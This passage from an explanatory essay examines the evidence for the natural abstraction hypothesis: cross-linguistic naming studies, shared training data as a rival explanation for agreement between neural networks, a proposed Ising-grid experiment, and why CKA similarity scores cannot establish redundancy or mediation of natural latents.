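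By contrast, Barbara Malt and colleagues (1999), in *Knowing versus Naming*, showed 60 household containers to speakers of English, Chinese and Spanish. The three groups largely agreed about which containers were similar, but divided them quite differently among words such as "bottle" and "jar". Agreement about similarity therefore doesn't settle where one concept ends and the next begins, and this caution also applies to the experiments on networks.

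Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan (2020) compared the meanings of 1,010 words across 41 languages, using a method much like neighbour overlap. Words for numbers, times and family relationships matched best. Words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well, which is a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, whose standard example is "tree". However, the method infers meanings from the texts in which words appear, so two languages' words for "tree" could refer to the same plants but match poorly because speakers write about trees in different contexts.

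### Shared data as a rival explanation

Networks may agree because people made all their inputs. Photographs show what somebody thought worth photographing, usually at human scale and from eye level, and captions mention what people find interesting. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would be expected to produce agreement on broad categories. The networks also have similar architectures and training methods. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others.

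In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Update*, a reader asked Wentworth how he could tell whether human-like structures in his results came from an objective process or from his own choices. Wentworth agreed that this was the right question and answered that most of his key results don't explicitly involve an observer. That is a fair answer for the theorems but not for experiments, where someone has to choose the data and the learners.

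The two explanations are hard to separate because all data come from the same world. If a data set recorded the world faithfully, sharing the data would be the same as sharing the world. The explanations differ only over what people add by selecting, framing and describing the data. Recordings that nobody composed for a human viewer are therefore more informative than photographs. *The Platonic Universe* (2026), by Trinidad Borrell and colleagues, compares models on observations of galaxies, which are recordings of this kind, but people still choose the instruments and the architectures.

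A better design would vary the world and the learners separately. For example, a researcher could simulate large Ising grids, in which distant blocks of spins have the same sign of magnetization when the grid is cold but are almost independent when it is hot. The researcher would train networks with different architectures and objectives on separate samples, without human labels, and show each network a different block.

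The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that the networks will agree about the sign on the cold grid, whatever their design. If they agree only when their architectures or objectives are similar, inductive bias is the better explanation. If they stop agreeing when their training samples no longer overlap, the shared samples caused the agreement. The hot grid is a control, because any agreement there between networks given different blocks must come from the learners or the measure.

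### Whether anyone has tested natural latents

In 2023, Lang, Chan and Jenner worried that the natural abstraction hypothesis, though largely empirical, had no major experiments supporting it. The *Natural abstractions* page of Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists Huh and colleagues' paper among the area's results, but most of the other titles are theoretical.

Wentworth has run a few small experiments himself. In one, he used a classifier of handwritten digits to test an idea about the breadth of the peaks that training finds, meaning how far a network's weights can change without spoiling its performance. A handful of digits that the network got wrong, or only just got right, dominated all the effects, and the phenomenon he had predicted did not matter much.

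He then tried to translate interpretable features between simple image-generating networks by applying the hypothesis approximately to the distributions of images they produced. He said this worked a lot better but revealed little about the networks' internals. The networks had learned from the same data, so the trial can't rule out the rival explanation. In 2023 he described his trials on digit networks as simple checks of the idea that abstractions are information relevant at a distance, and said they did not test redundancy or minimal latents.

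The larger studies measure only similarity, and a high score doesn't guarantee either condition for a natural latent. Suppose two networks both see X1 from the shared-bit pair, and both store only its private bit. Their representations are identical, so every similarity score is perfect. But X2 gives no information about the private bit, so the redundancy error is a full bit. The private bit also explains none of what X1 and X2 share, so the mediation error is a full bit too.

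Comparing images with captions comes closer to testing redundancy, because each network receives a different observable. If all the similarities matched exactly, either observable would be enough to work out the shared representation. But a score can be high without an exact match. In the noisy-copy pair, a network that stores X1 and a network that stores X2 have a CKA of 0.8² = 0.64, although each bit leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other. Even an exact match doesn't guarantee mediation. If two networks recorded only whether a picture or caption was about an animal, their representations would match exactly, but the picture and caption would still share information about the species.

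A low CKA score doesn't show that translation is impossible. Suppose Alice's network stores only the shared bit B, and Bob's stores B and 99 unrelated bits, all with equal weight. Their CKA is 1/√100 = 0.1, yet anyone can read B directly from Bob's representation. The translation theorem of Wentworth and Lorell covers this situation.

A direct test would divide the data into observables and measure the mediation and redundancy errors for a latent found inside a trained network. One commenter on Wentworth's work suggested training networks on inputs such as spin grids or pictures of cats to produce a summary that makes the parts of an input as independent as possible, with a penalty for extra information. One could then check whether different networks, or human scientists, arrive at the same summary. The penalty favors a small mediator but doesn't ensure redundancy, so the experimenter would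 also have to test whether each part of the input reveals the summary. Both measurements require estimating information in high-dimensional data, which was also the main obstacle in the dispute over whether deep networks compress their inputs.
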